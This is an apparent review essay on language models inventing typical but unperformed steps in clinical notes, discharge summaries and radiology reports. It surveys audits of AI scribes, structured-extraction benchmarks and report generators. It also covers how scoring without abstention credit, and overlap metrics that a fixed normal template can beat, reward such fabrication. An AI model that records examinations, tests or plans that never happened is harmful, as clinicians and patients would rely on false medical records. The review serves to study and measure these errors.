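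In the earlier calculation about coughs, the doctor had examined the chest in 64% of the visits whose transcripts didn't mention it. With no penalty, writing that the doctor examined the chest earns 0.64 points on average. With a threshold of 0.5 it still earns 0.28, but at 0.75 it loses 0.44.

However, even a high threshold is not enough for a report if the grader checks only whether a statement is true, because a true statement can still be unsupported. The grader has to compare the note with the transcript. The invented examination then gets no credit, and any penalty makes it score lower than a blank. A grader that uses the doctor's note as the answer key would give the invented examination credit whenever the doctor had written the same thing.

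Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Their survey did not measure how this scoring changes a model's behaviour. Scoring also can't fully explain the PhantomFill results, because GPT-5.5 almost always abstained when responding in prose.

### What clinicians write and what they do

A doctor's own note is an imperfect reference for what happened in a visit. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency doctors in training with what happened in 180 visits. Observers followed the doctors, recorded the conversations and ticked off each step of the physical examination. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time.

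The recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems that the notes listed as covered by questions about symptoms, and the observers confirmed 53.2% of those listed as examined. For examinations, the researchers counted only statements that implied a visible action. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because it implies listening with a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not.

One boilerplate sentence explains much of the first figure. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. Without that sentence, the confirmed share rises to 54.2%.

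Unconfirmed examinations were most common for the body parts least relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose or throat, compared with three of 55 documented examinations of the abdomen or genitals. One would expect this pattern if doctors examined the part that hurt and used standard text for the rest.

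Berdahl and colleagues point to the widespread use of automatically inserted text in these parts of the record, and to American payment rules that have linked reimbursement to documentation since 1995. They could not separate the effects of templates, copied text and other causes. All nine doctors came from one training programme, and the observers, mostly students, may have missed some steps.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared notes with transcripts from 49 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The clinics' software offers templates that insert generic text, including physical examination findings. Nearly half of the notes contained information that reviewers could not find in the transcripts, though a transcript can miss an examination done in silence. Weiner and colleagues name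 templates as a likely contributor but did not test this. In an earlier study they cite, actors posed as patients and secretly recorded 105 visits, and the notes of those visits contained 181 false findings.

Models trained on such records probably learn to write steps that nobody performed. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a model. A note reads the same whether or not the examination took place, so a model cannot learn the difference from the note alone.

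Models could also learn the same habit from accurate notes. If a doctor examines a patient's lungs without speaking and correctly writes "lungs clear," a model trained on the note and the transcript gets a finding that nothing in the conversation supports. Developers would therefore need to mark which findings came from outside the transcript, as well as remove false notes from the training data.

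Required fields can distort human records too. New York State asks emergency departments to record the employment and commute of every patient they admit. *Meaningless Use* (Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues, 2023) starts from the expectation that busy clinicians will ignore such a request or enter wrong information to finish quickly.

### Adding "not stated" to the form

The obvious remedy is to allow "not stated" as an answer in every field, but the effect of a similar option in PhantomFill varied by model. Adding "insufficient evidence" cut GPT-5.5's rate of invention from 100% to 0%, and all its forms remained valid. No other model reached 0% while keeping its forms valid. Sonnet stayed at 90%, and Haiku rose from 0% to 58% because it had refused to fill in the stricter form but often filled in the more permissive one with inventions.

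Usman also used constrained decoding to force five open models to complete the form, with "insufficient evidence" among the permitted values. In about 200 trials, no model used it for sentiment. Two models used it 12 times in total for how controversial the post was, usually after inventing everything else. Usman argues that the models decline to use the option where it would mean not giving an answer. This attributes a motive to the models, but the counts show only that they rarely chose an available option.

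Lee (2026) found in *Repair, Not Improvement* that forcing a model to choose from a list can make it less likely to abstain, even when abstaining is one of the options. Three small versions of Qwen3, an open model, had to pick one of ten tools for a user's request or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Compared with free answers, forcing the choice through constrained decoding lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points. It did not clearly raise the share in any of the six. When a suitable tool existed, the constraint made the models better at choosing it. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may handle the choice better.

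A "not stated" value must also stay distinct from "no". *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.4 on filling in 17 fields from hospital discharge summaries. The options were "yes", "no" for something the summary explicitly ruled out, and "not documented". Murin worded the same task in three ways and compared the answers. Most of the disagreement disappeared when "no" and "not documented" were counted as the same answer.

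The models therefore gave fairly consistent answers about whether a finding was present, but not about whether the summary denied it or didn't mention it. Treating an unmentioned finding as denied produces boilerplate negatives. In one example, a questionnaire-style prompt produced "no" for cognitive impairment where the other two prompts produced "not documented". Automatically rewriting the questionnaire reduced the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. Murin had no human answers for comparison, so these results measure consistency rather than accuracy.

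Some designs require evidence for every value. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the plan for a prostate cancer study, tells the model to return an empty value for anything the record doesn't state. A program then deletes any value whose quotation doesn't appear word for word in the record. *BatteryLake* (2026), which collects data on ageing batteries, also requires the quotation to imply the value. Without that condition, a value could be accepted with a genuine quotation that doesn't support it.

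Requiring a model's quotations to match the source exactly can leave the record incomplete, because the check rejects correct values if the model has slightly reworded the quotation. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a system that gives a model three attempts to extract each item from a summary of a cancer case, then leaves out any item that still fails its checks. It logs these failures separately from items that the summary doesn't mention, so a reader can tell a technical failure from a gap in the source.

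### Broken forms and fewer fields

If the software doesn't enforce the form, some outputs will be unusable. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on editing 70 hospital admission notes. The form included a field for missing or unclear information. Without enforcement, the least reliable model returned invalid forms for 18.6% to 21.4% of the notes, even after a retry. With enforcement, all three models returned only valid forms.

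Yang and colleagues did not check whether the notes were clinically correct, and a valid form can contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that 17% to 31% of values were wrong even for models whose forms met the specification more than 97% of the time. Those percentages include every kind of error, not only invented values.

Enforcing the form can also reduce the share of valid outputs. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models to extract data from 35 documents, including contracts and financial reports, and the valid share fell from 51% to 37% when the form was enforced. Most of the drop occurred because all three providers' systems rejected the form for résumés outright, which eliminated 26 valid outputs, compared with a net loss of 30. The researchers suggest a different explanation, that a model in difficulty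 can no longer skip a field or leave it empty.

Making a field optional doesn't guarantee that a model will leave it blank. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a form with twenty fields for searching an online database, although the task needed only three. In every search, two models filled in something they could not have known, such as the code for the next page of results. Five others never did. Cutting the form to the three relevant fields eliminated the extra entries because the fields for them were gone.

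Developers of a nursing handover tool in Taiwan also stopped using the model to fill in some fields. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers instructed the model not to add new values and required nurses to check every note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The tool now displays vital signs directly from the record, and the model summarises only narrative material such as radiology reports.

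## Clinical notes and discharge summaries

Health services use language models in two ways where this error matters. One is to shorten what a doctor has already written, such as turning a long emergency department note into a discharge summary. The other is to draft the note itself with an AI scribe, a program that listens to the visit. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported that 27 different scribes were in use in England's health service.

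Researchers who audit these documents usually count additions, omissions and misstatements. They don't record whether an added statement describes what normally happens in such a case, so their totals don't measure how often script-completion confabulation occurs. Their lists of individual errors are more useful, because they show what the models added.

### Plans that nobody made

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a discharge summary from the doctor's notes for each of 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department. All the patients were adults who went home or to another facility without being admitted to the hospital. The prompt included the instruction "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." Two emergency doctors in training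 compared each summary with its note.

Only 10% of the summaries misstated something in the note, but 42% added something that was not in it, and 47% left out something the reviewers considered relevant. A third had no errors. The reviewers' comments describe 48 additions.

| What GPT-4 added | Number |
|---|---|
| Words in place of a redacted passage | 15 |
| Specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged | 11 |
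| Return precautions (when to come back to the emergency department) | 7 |
| A plan to continue medication as prescribed | 3 |
| Follow-up with the patient's own doctor | 3 |
| Other follow-up instructions | 3 |
| Treatment that the patient did not receive | 3 |
| A symptom, a diagnosis or a cause | 3 |

Twenty-seven of the 48 concern what should happen after the visit. Williams and colleagues remark that these instructions were often appropriate for the patient, as if they came from a standard set for the diagnosis, which describes a script well. They did not check whether GPT-4 repeats the same instructions for other patients with the same diagnosis, or writes them when it has no note, so script completion is a plausible but unproven explanation.

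The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with likely words, such as "headache", instead of leaving them blank. A hospital summarising its own complete records would not have these gaps. Redaction may also explain some of the other additions. One reviewer observed that a note had no return precautions in its "non-redacted portion", so the doctor may have written some in the part that GPT-4 never received. When the researchers set aside the redactions, follow-up instructions and return precautions, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

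The reviewers in this study compared each summary with the doctor's note, not with the visit itself. If a doctor told a patient when to come back but didn't write it down, the reviewers counted the same advice in the summary as an addition. They also counted a standard examination copied from the note as correct even if the doctor had typed it without performing it, which Berdahl and colleagues found to be common.

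Some of the misstatements also fit the definition of script-completion confabulation. One summary reported that the patient had received acetaminophen, which a doctor had ordered but nobody had given. Another described a pelvic scan as negative when it wasn't. In three cases GPT-4 got the follow-up wrong, such as by advising a patient to arrange appointments that were already booked.

A senior emergency doctor scored each error from 0 to 7 for the harm it could do. The average was 0.57 for all errors and 0.42 for additions. A low average is to be expected, because advice to see a specialist or to return if symptoms get worse is usually harmless. The most dangerous addition, which scored 6, filled a redacted passage with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so these figures don't describe current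 models.

Invented plans also turn up in notes from real visits. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of its drafts and found hallucinations in 41, or 11.5%. They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for how dangerous it would be if nobody corrected it. Advice about substance abuse that the physician had not given scored 0. An incorrect statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, scored 5. Both statements would look normal in most notes.

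A third draft simplified a medication instruction to "take for one month", although the physician had made continuing the medication depend on a condition. The draft clearly replaced an unusual instruction with an ordinary one. Other erroneous instructions, such as an order to start aspirin for ankle pain, are harder to call typical.

The physicians had attended the visits, so they could recognise inventions that a transcript would not reveal, but two features of the pilot probably lowered the number they reported. The survey asked only about information that was both undiscussed and inaccurate, so a true but unsupported "lungs clear" would not have been counted. The physicians also relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Like Bower's readers, a physician who has seen similar patients all day may mistake a typical step in a draft for one that happened, though the pilot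 did not test this.

Serious inventions appear to be most common in the plan section. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check 450 notes sentence by sentence against transcripts of mock consultations. The doctors found 191 invented sentences and classed 84 of them as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The paper reports the shares of major inventions as 21% in the plan, 10.5% in the assessment and 5.2% in the symptoms. These percentages match 40, 20 and 10 of the 191 inventions, so nearly half of the 84 major ones would be in the plan.

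This agrees with the emergency department study, where most additions were also in the plan or in a section for other events. But the agreement is weaker evidence because both studies used GPT-4 versions from June 2023. An invented sentence in a plan is also more likely to count as major because the plan contains treatment decisions. In addition, Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes.

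A model can also supply the usual reason for a step that did take place. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British family doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records, each with ten consultations, and GPT-4 summarised them in late 2023 and early 2024. One summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose of metformin because the patient had tolerated the starting dose of 500 mg. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether blood sugar control was getting worse.

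GPT-4 replaced the actual reason for the dose increase with a typical one, since worsening control is a common reason to increase diabetes treatment. The summary reports the increase correctly, but the stated reason implies a test result that doesn't exist, and a doctor who believed it might think the patient's disease was progressing. The example is clear, but it was the only error in the 70 AI summaries that a rater labelled a hallucination.

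### Examinations by telephone

The audits described so far used models and products from 2023 and 2024. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and obtained most of the notes in August 2026. The consultations were 57 recordings of British family doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Scribes B and C listened to recordings. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for nearly every consultation, so the three scribes produced 565 notes in total.

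Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 errors. It rated more than half of them unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute the remaining 5,898, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes. With a more lenient instruction, the reviewing model would have flagged nearly every note in a sample. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Between them, they also accepted all 13 rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in, which makes their approval weaker evidence.

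A clustering program sorted 563 of the 618 findings into 17 groups by the similarity of their descriptions. Four of the groups fit the definition of script-completion confabulation well.

| Group | Findings | Consultations | Scribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | B, C | Examination findings from a telephone call |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C | A heart tracing still to be booked appears as performed that day |
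| Counselling or negative history that never occurred | 20 | 8 | B, C | The clinician asks whether an earlier doctor explained the risks of aspirin, and the note records that advice as given in this visit |
| Options recorded as orders | 14 | 4 | A, C | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions |

In one of the telephone calls, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't. Scribe C's note still has an examination section that describes the rash. The model took the findings from the patient's own account and invented the examination. This matters even if the description is accurate, because a reader would give more weight to a doctor's observation of a rash than to a patient's description of it over the telephone.

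One would also expect this error from a standard layout with a section for examination findings, but the researchers did not test whether the layout caused it. They could not say how often the error occurs because their material had no reliable labels for remote consultations, so the number of telephone calls that produced a correct note is unknown.

In the planned-test and option groups, the consultation mentions a step that usually goes ahead, and the note records it as done. A smaller group of 11 findings, all from one consultation, follows the same pattern. The clinician proposes a thumb splint and immediately changes it to a wrist brace, but the note reads "Thumb spica applied". In another group of 10 findings, the note turns an urgent warning into routine follow-up. For example, the clinician tells the patient to make urgent contact after any sudden weight gain, but the note includes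 weight gain in the instructions for booking an ordinary appointment.

The cause is harder to judge for 16 findings in which patients reported swelling or redness but the notes recorded that they denied it. A denial is the more usual entry, so a script might explain these errors. But all 16 came from the two scribes that worked from audio, and a speech recognition error could also have turned a "yes" into a "no".

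The four largest groups, with 301 findings in total, mostly do not fit the script-completion pattern. The largest, with 111, is failures with allergies and medication. Many of these are omissions, and others replace one drug with another, such as Cetraben, an emollient, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. The Next Web reports similar errors from a warning by Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. In one, a scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which reversed its meaning. Mix-ups between similar-sounding names and missing words are more likely to come from misheard or mistranscribed speech than from an expectation about medical visits.

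One allergy error went against the script. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy instead of the usual entry of no allergies. A false aspirin allergy could be more dangerous than the usual entry, because aspirin is a standard treatment for a suspected heart attack.

The next largest group is 93 findings of invented names and sexes. When a patient's name was inaudible in a recording, one note gave the name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Patients have no usual name, so a script cannot supply one. The other two large groups are 53 diagnoses that Scribe A left out and 44 vague times, such as "yesterday", that became exact dates. In ordinary use, a scribe with access to the patient's record would already have the name, the sex and the date of the visit. Excluding the groups for names and sexes and for exact dates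 lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The four groups in the table contain 108 of the 618 findings, or about one in six. That fraction is only a rough guide to how many errors were of this type, because several searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The 42 findings about examinations represent only about 13. Some groups also come from very few consultations. For example, the findings about options recorded as orders come from only four.

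The count of plans recorded as done may be too low. The reviewing models upheld only 25 of 552 proposed errors in that category (4.5%), the lowest share of any category, compared with 32.2% for wrong doses and measurements. A dose is easy to check against a transcript, but whether "we'll get an ECG" justifies "ECG performed" can depend on what happened after the recording ended. The low share could equally mean that most of the proposed errors were not errors.

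The authors all work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such systems need evaluation. They did not test any of Composo's own products. They published their prompts and findings but not the notes or the names of the three scribes, so outsiders cannot check the results for a particular product.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

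Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies. The lowest rate comes from Asgari and colleagues, and it is so low partly because they divide by the number of sentences.

Hallucinations can also be measured by the share of users who report them. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, surveyed clinicians at an Australian hospital service after a 2024 trial. Of the 43 who replied, 47% reported hallucinations in the scribe's output. The invented details included drug allergies, blood pressure, living arrangements and smoking status, all standard entries in a medical note. The researchers also describe a tendency towards "particular diagnoses and their typical features", which is close to a description of script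 completion, but they don't report how often it occurred.

| Study | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Sentences in a note that the transcript does not support |
| Taylor | 11.5% | Notes with information that the physician considers undiscussed and inaccurate |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% | Notes with any verified failure, including omissions |
| Williams and colleagues | 42% | Summaries with something that the doctor's note does not contain |
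| Memon and colleagues | 47% | Users who report having seen a hallucination |

GPT-4's error rates in the mock consultations and the emergency department differ almost thirtyfold, but they aren't directly comparable because the first is per sentence and the second is per summary. The mock consultation notes had about 29 sentences each. If the 191 invented sentences had all been in different notes, 42% of the 450 notes would have contained one, the same rate as for the emergency summaries. If they had been scattered at random, the share would have been about 35%. If they had all been in a handful of notes, it could have been below 2%. The published totals don't show how the invented sentences were distributed.

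Rates per user have the opposite problem, because they rise with use. Clinicians in the Australian trial averaged 75 consultations with the scribe. If 1% of notes contained a hallucination, and the errors were spread evenly among users, about 53% of clinicians would see at least one in 75 notes. The survey result of 47% is compatible with a rate below 1% per note. At the 11.5% per note that the California physicians found, practically everyone would have seen one. The products may have differed, or clinicians may have noticed more errors when they had to rate each draft than when they answered a survey at the end of a trial.

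Even two rates per note can count different errors. The physicians in California excluded statements that were true but undiscussed, while the reviewers in San Francisco had no way to know whether an addition was true and counted it if it was missing from the note. The census figure of 31.3% includes omissions and misplaced text, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The pooled rate of 1.47% combines 18 sets of 25 notes, including some from prompts that performed badly and one set that clinicians wrote.

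### Omissions and misreadings

In most audits, omissions are more common than additions. GPT-4's emergency summaries had 64 omissions and 48 additions. The physicians in California found omissions in 18% of drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Their own audit is an exception, with 143 omissions and 181 additions, but this may be due more to the reviewing models than to the scribes, because those models confirmed 6.1% of the proposed omissions and 24.6% of the proposed fabrications.

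It is less clear whether inventions or omissions do more harm. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of invented sentences as major, against 16.7% of omitted ones, and conclude that inventions are more likely to cause harm. This is true of an individual error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions. In the California drafts, nine hallucinations and seven omissions received one of the two highest severity scores. In San Francisco, omissions had the higher average score, 0.67 against 0.42. A hospital trying to reduce the total harm from such notes has good reason to work on omissions at least as much as on invented steps.

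Counts of omissions depend more on the reviewers' judgment than counts of additions do, because every summary has to leave something out. GPT-4 reduced notes of about 800 words to about 235, and the reviewers had to decide which missing details mattered. They agreed slightly less often about omissions than about additions.

Omissions can also make a case look more typical than it was. In San Francisco, GPT-4 most often left out abnormal examination findings, such as a heart murmur and a cut on a patient's left side. It did this 13 times, but left out relevant normal findings only five times. One summary did not mention that a patient had refused a rectal examination, and another left out the change in a patient's chest pain, which had become constant.

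These numbers do not show that GPT-4 omits unusual findings more often than normal ones. Reviewers are more likely to object to a missing murmur than to a missing normal heartbeat, and nobody counted how many findings of each kind were in the original notes. Leaving out a murmur is also not script-completion confabulation unless the summary goes on to describe the heart as normal, because the omission alone doesn't state anything false.

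Research on news summaries raises a more direct objection. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) classified 100 unsupported statements from summaries by models that did fairly well at the task. In 83 of them, the model had misread the article, for instance by naming the wrong person. In the other 17, it had added something the article did not contain, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B. If the same were true of clinical notes, adding a usual step would be a minor problem among capable models.

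The emergency summaries show almost exactly the reverse. Of their 58 unsupported statements, 48 (83%) were additions and 10 were misstatements. Additions still make up 77% when the redacted passages are excluded. The counts were closer in the census of scribes, with 181 additions and 207 wrong statements.

The contrast may arise because readers expect a discharge summary to contain a plan, even when the doctor's note has none. A news summary has no required parts, so a model can leave out a topic it has no information about. Ravichander and colleagues also found that the task makes a difference. When models had to rewrite a text in simpler language, 49 of 100 unsupported statements contained an insertion and 49 a substitution. But the studies also differ in their models and in how they classified errors, so the expected plan is only a possible reason for the contrast.

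A misreading can also be script completion. If a model writes "daily" when the patient said "every other day", the answer was in the source and the model got it wrong, so the news study would count the error among the 83 rather than the 17. Ravichander and colleagues recorded whether each error concerned a person, an action or a circumstance, but not whether the wrong version was more typical than the right one. Their result shows that additions were rare in news summaries by the stronger models, but not how often those models replaced an unusual detail with a usual one.

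Additions may also be harder to eliminate than misstatements. Williams and colleagues gave the same 100 notes to GPT-3.5, an older model. The share of summaries with a misstatement fell from 36% with GPT-3.5 to 10% with GPT-4, while the share with an addition fell only from 64% to 42%. The share with an omission hardly changed, from 50% to 47%. This comparison covers only one pair of old models, and the trend may not have continued.

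Notes written by people contain the same kinds of errors, so a model's error rate means little without a comparison. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write the notes in one of their 18 sets, and found slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than in GPT-4's notes. Shemtob and colleagues compared 70 summaries by GPT-4 with 70 by doctors. Raters reported 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors', and judged that GPT-4 left out important information less often. The raters were not told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, which could have influenced their ratings. The census of scribes had no clinician-written notes for comparison.

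Changing the prompt has reduced omissions more than hallucinations. In one series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a structured form from 25 transcripts and write "not mentioned" wherever a transcript lacked the information. Rewriting the prompt reduced major omissions from 61 to zero and hallucinations only from four to three, though there were too few hallucinations at the start to leave much room for improvement.

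In a different experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each transcript before it wrote the note. Compared with notes written directly from the transcript, major hallucinations rose from four to 25 and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. GPT-4 may have added or lost details both while making the list and while writing from it, but the researchers did not trace where the new errors came from.

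## Reports on images and video

A chest X-ray always shows the patient's lungs, whereas a transcript may not mention them. If a model writes "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) about an X-ray that shows none, the sentence matches the image even if the model would have written it about any X-ray. Comparing one report with one image therefore can't show whether the model used the image.

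To test whether a model reports what it was shown or what is usual, an experimenter can add a fifth leg to a picture of a dog, cut a step out of a video, or supply no image at all, and see whether the report changes. The correct answer is rarely in doubt, because the experimenter made the change.

If the report stays the same, the model may have lost the detail while encoding the image, or it may have encoded the detail but a strong prior overrode it. As with the clinic note, both failures can produce the same output. Distinguishing them requires a control, such as checking whether the detail is still present inside the model or using a task in which there is nothing to see.

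### The always-normal report

Radiology report generators are models that write reports on medical scans. Most scans of a given type share the same normal findings, and radiologists describe them in much the same words. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* that 71% of the statements in one collection of reports on chest CT (a three-dimensional X-ray scan) were negatives such as "no pleural effusion".

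Researchers have often scored generated reports by how many words they share with the radiologist's. Suppose a patient has a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

| Writer | Report | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. No pleural effusion. There is a small left pneumothorax. | |
| Model A | The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 82% |
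| Model B | Small pneumothorax on the left. Heart size normal. Lungs clear. No effusion. | 45% |

ROUGE-L, a common measure, calculates the overlap between two reports as twice the number of words they share in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both. Model A shares 14 words with the radiologist and scores 28/34. Model B shares only 7 and scores 14/31, although it is right about everything. Model A could write the same four sentences for every patient and get a high score without ever reporting an abnormality.

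In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) tried this with real scans. They used one common normal report from the training data, unchanged, for every patient in the test set. On 1,549 chest CT scans, this fixed report had a higher ROUGE-L score (0.448) than any of the 11 models. NV-Reason-CT, the model with the fewest clinically significant errors, scored 0.250. The fixed report ranked last on measures based on which abnormalities a report names.

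The fixed report also did well when Corbière and colleagues counted clinically significant errors. In 38 of 41 tests on CT scans, the model made significantly more of these errors than the fixed report. Chest X-ray models did better, beating the fixed report in six of 30 tests. The fixed report did well partly because the scoring counts an invented abnormality as an error, but counts an invented normal finding only if the radiologist's report contradicts it. A language model counted the errors. Radiologists who checked a sample agreed with 93.6% of the errors it identified, but downgraded 25 of the 100 that it had called significant.

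The CT models lost mainly because they added abnormalities, sometimes almost regardless of the image. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. A reader learns very little from CT-CHAT's report of atelectasis, because it multiplies the odds of atelectasis by only 57/49, or about 1.2. The corresponding rates for NV-Reason-CT were 47% and 11%, which give a factor of about 4.3. Another model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose radiologist had described a prostate.

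Corbière and colleagues attribute these errors to priors. That is reasonable for atelectasis, a common finding. But a hysterectomy is not typical of any group of patients that includes men, so Merlin's error is a fixed pattern in its output rather than the completion of a script. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), one model, Lingshu, both reported a breathing tube in a patient who had none and left out a large pneumothorax in a young man with chest pain.

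### Denying what the scan shows

False normal findings fit the definition of script-completion confabulation better. Li and colleagues found 33 to 64 false denials per 100 reports from three earlier CT systems. In a false denial, the system denied a finding that the radiologist had reported. The systems recovered only 11% to 25% of the abnormal findings.

Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, found that four models' reports on CT scans clustered around a few generic texts, a pattern they call template collapse. SAMF, which had the highest ROUGE-L score of the four, detected almost none of the rarest quarter of abnormalities.

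Poor vision and a strong prior probably both contribute. Small abnormalities are hard to find in a three-dimensional scan, and Maye-Lasserre and colleagues blame both weak signals from the image encoder and training that rewards common phrases. Their system uses a separate classifier to detect abnormalities before a language model writes the report, and it found 63% of the rarest ones. But it also uses a different image encoder, so better vision could explain some of the improvement.

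Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two versions of their system that used the same image encoder. In one, the language model wrote the report directly. In the other, a classifier first decided which findings to report as present, which to deny and which to leave out. Adding this step reduced false denials from 30 to 20.5 per 100 reports. The two versions also arranged the text differently, but the result suggests the encoded image contained information that the language model didn't use on its own.

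One detail of the experiments is better evidence of a strong prior. When the plan listed enlarged lymph nodes in the middle of the chest as present, an early version still wrote only the common sentence "No pathological LAP was detected in the mediastinum" in 39% of cases (LAP is lymphadenopathy, or enlarged nodes). The classifier had already detected the nodes, so poor image recognition is an unlikely cause. A different way of matching sentences to findings during training cut the figure to 12%.

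False denials rose from 20.5 to 52.8 per 100 reports when the plan had to mark every possible finding as present or absent and could not leave any out. Many findings the classifier missed became denials. Required fields had a similar effect on GPT-5.5 in PhantomFill.

Some systems are designed to report a finding as absent unless they detect it. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) describes a template that does this for effusion and pneumothorax, so if the detector misses a pneumothorax, the report says there is none.

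Common scores do little to discourage this. Li and colleagues analysed 7,820 generated reports with GREEN, a measure that uses a language model to compare findings. Even when a finding was present, reports that denied it scored about one point out of 100 higher than reports that left it out, the same gain as for reports that correctly included it. Scores also depend on the radiologist's habits. In *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), scores on many measures changed substantially when the reference report followed a different practice, such as listing fewer normal findings.

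### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiologists usually compare a scan with earlier ones. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-ray reports, for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior". They found at least one in 76.3% of the reports, though some matches were not comparisons, as in "bony change". Models trained on these reports also made comparisons, although they received no earlier scan. One wrote that the outlines of the heart and the middle of the chest "are stable".

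A model can write "unchanged" in a radiology report when it has no earlier scan, so poor vision can't explain the error. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) traces it to the training data. Radiologists can accurately write "unchanged" because they have the earlier scan, but a model trained on their reports without that scan learns to write the word with nothing to support it.

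Ramesh and colleagues used a second model to delete the comparisons from the training reports, then retrained an existing system on the edited reports. The retrained system scored slightly better against reports from which medical annotators had removed such comparisons. However, it assembled its output from sentences in the edited training reports, so deleting the comparisons from those reports was almost certain to remove them from the output.

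A year later, *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) reported the same remedy for a model that writes its own sentences. At first, 43.0% of its reports referred to an earlier scan. After the researchers removed sentences with such references from the training data and retrained the model, these errors fell by 99.8%, but a measure of diagnostic accuracy also fell by 4.0%.

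These models are old, but the experiment directly tests whether a model can learn to make unsupported statements from accurate reports. The studies of clinical notes could only suggest that it can.

### Animals with an extra leg

It is often hard to tell what a model could have detected in a radiology image. Vo, Dang and colleagues used much simpler images in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They had an image generator add one leg to each of 91 animals, making 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and checked the pictures by hand. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, "How many legs does this animal have?" Other tests used altered logos, flags, chessboards and game boards, optical illusions, and patterned grids.

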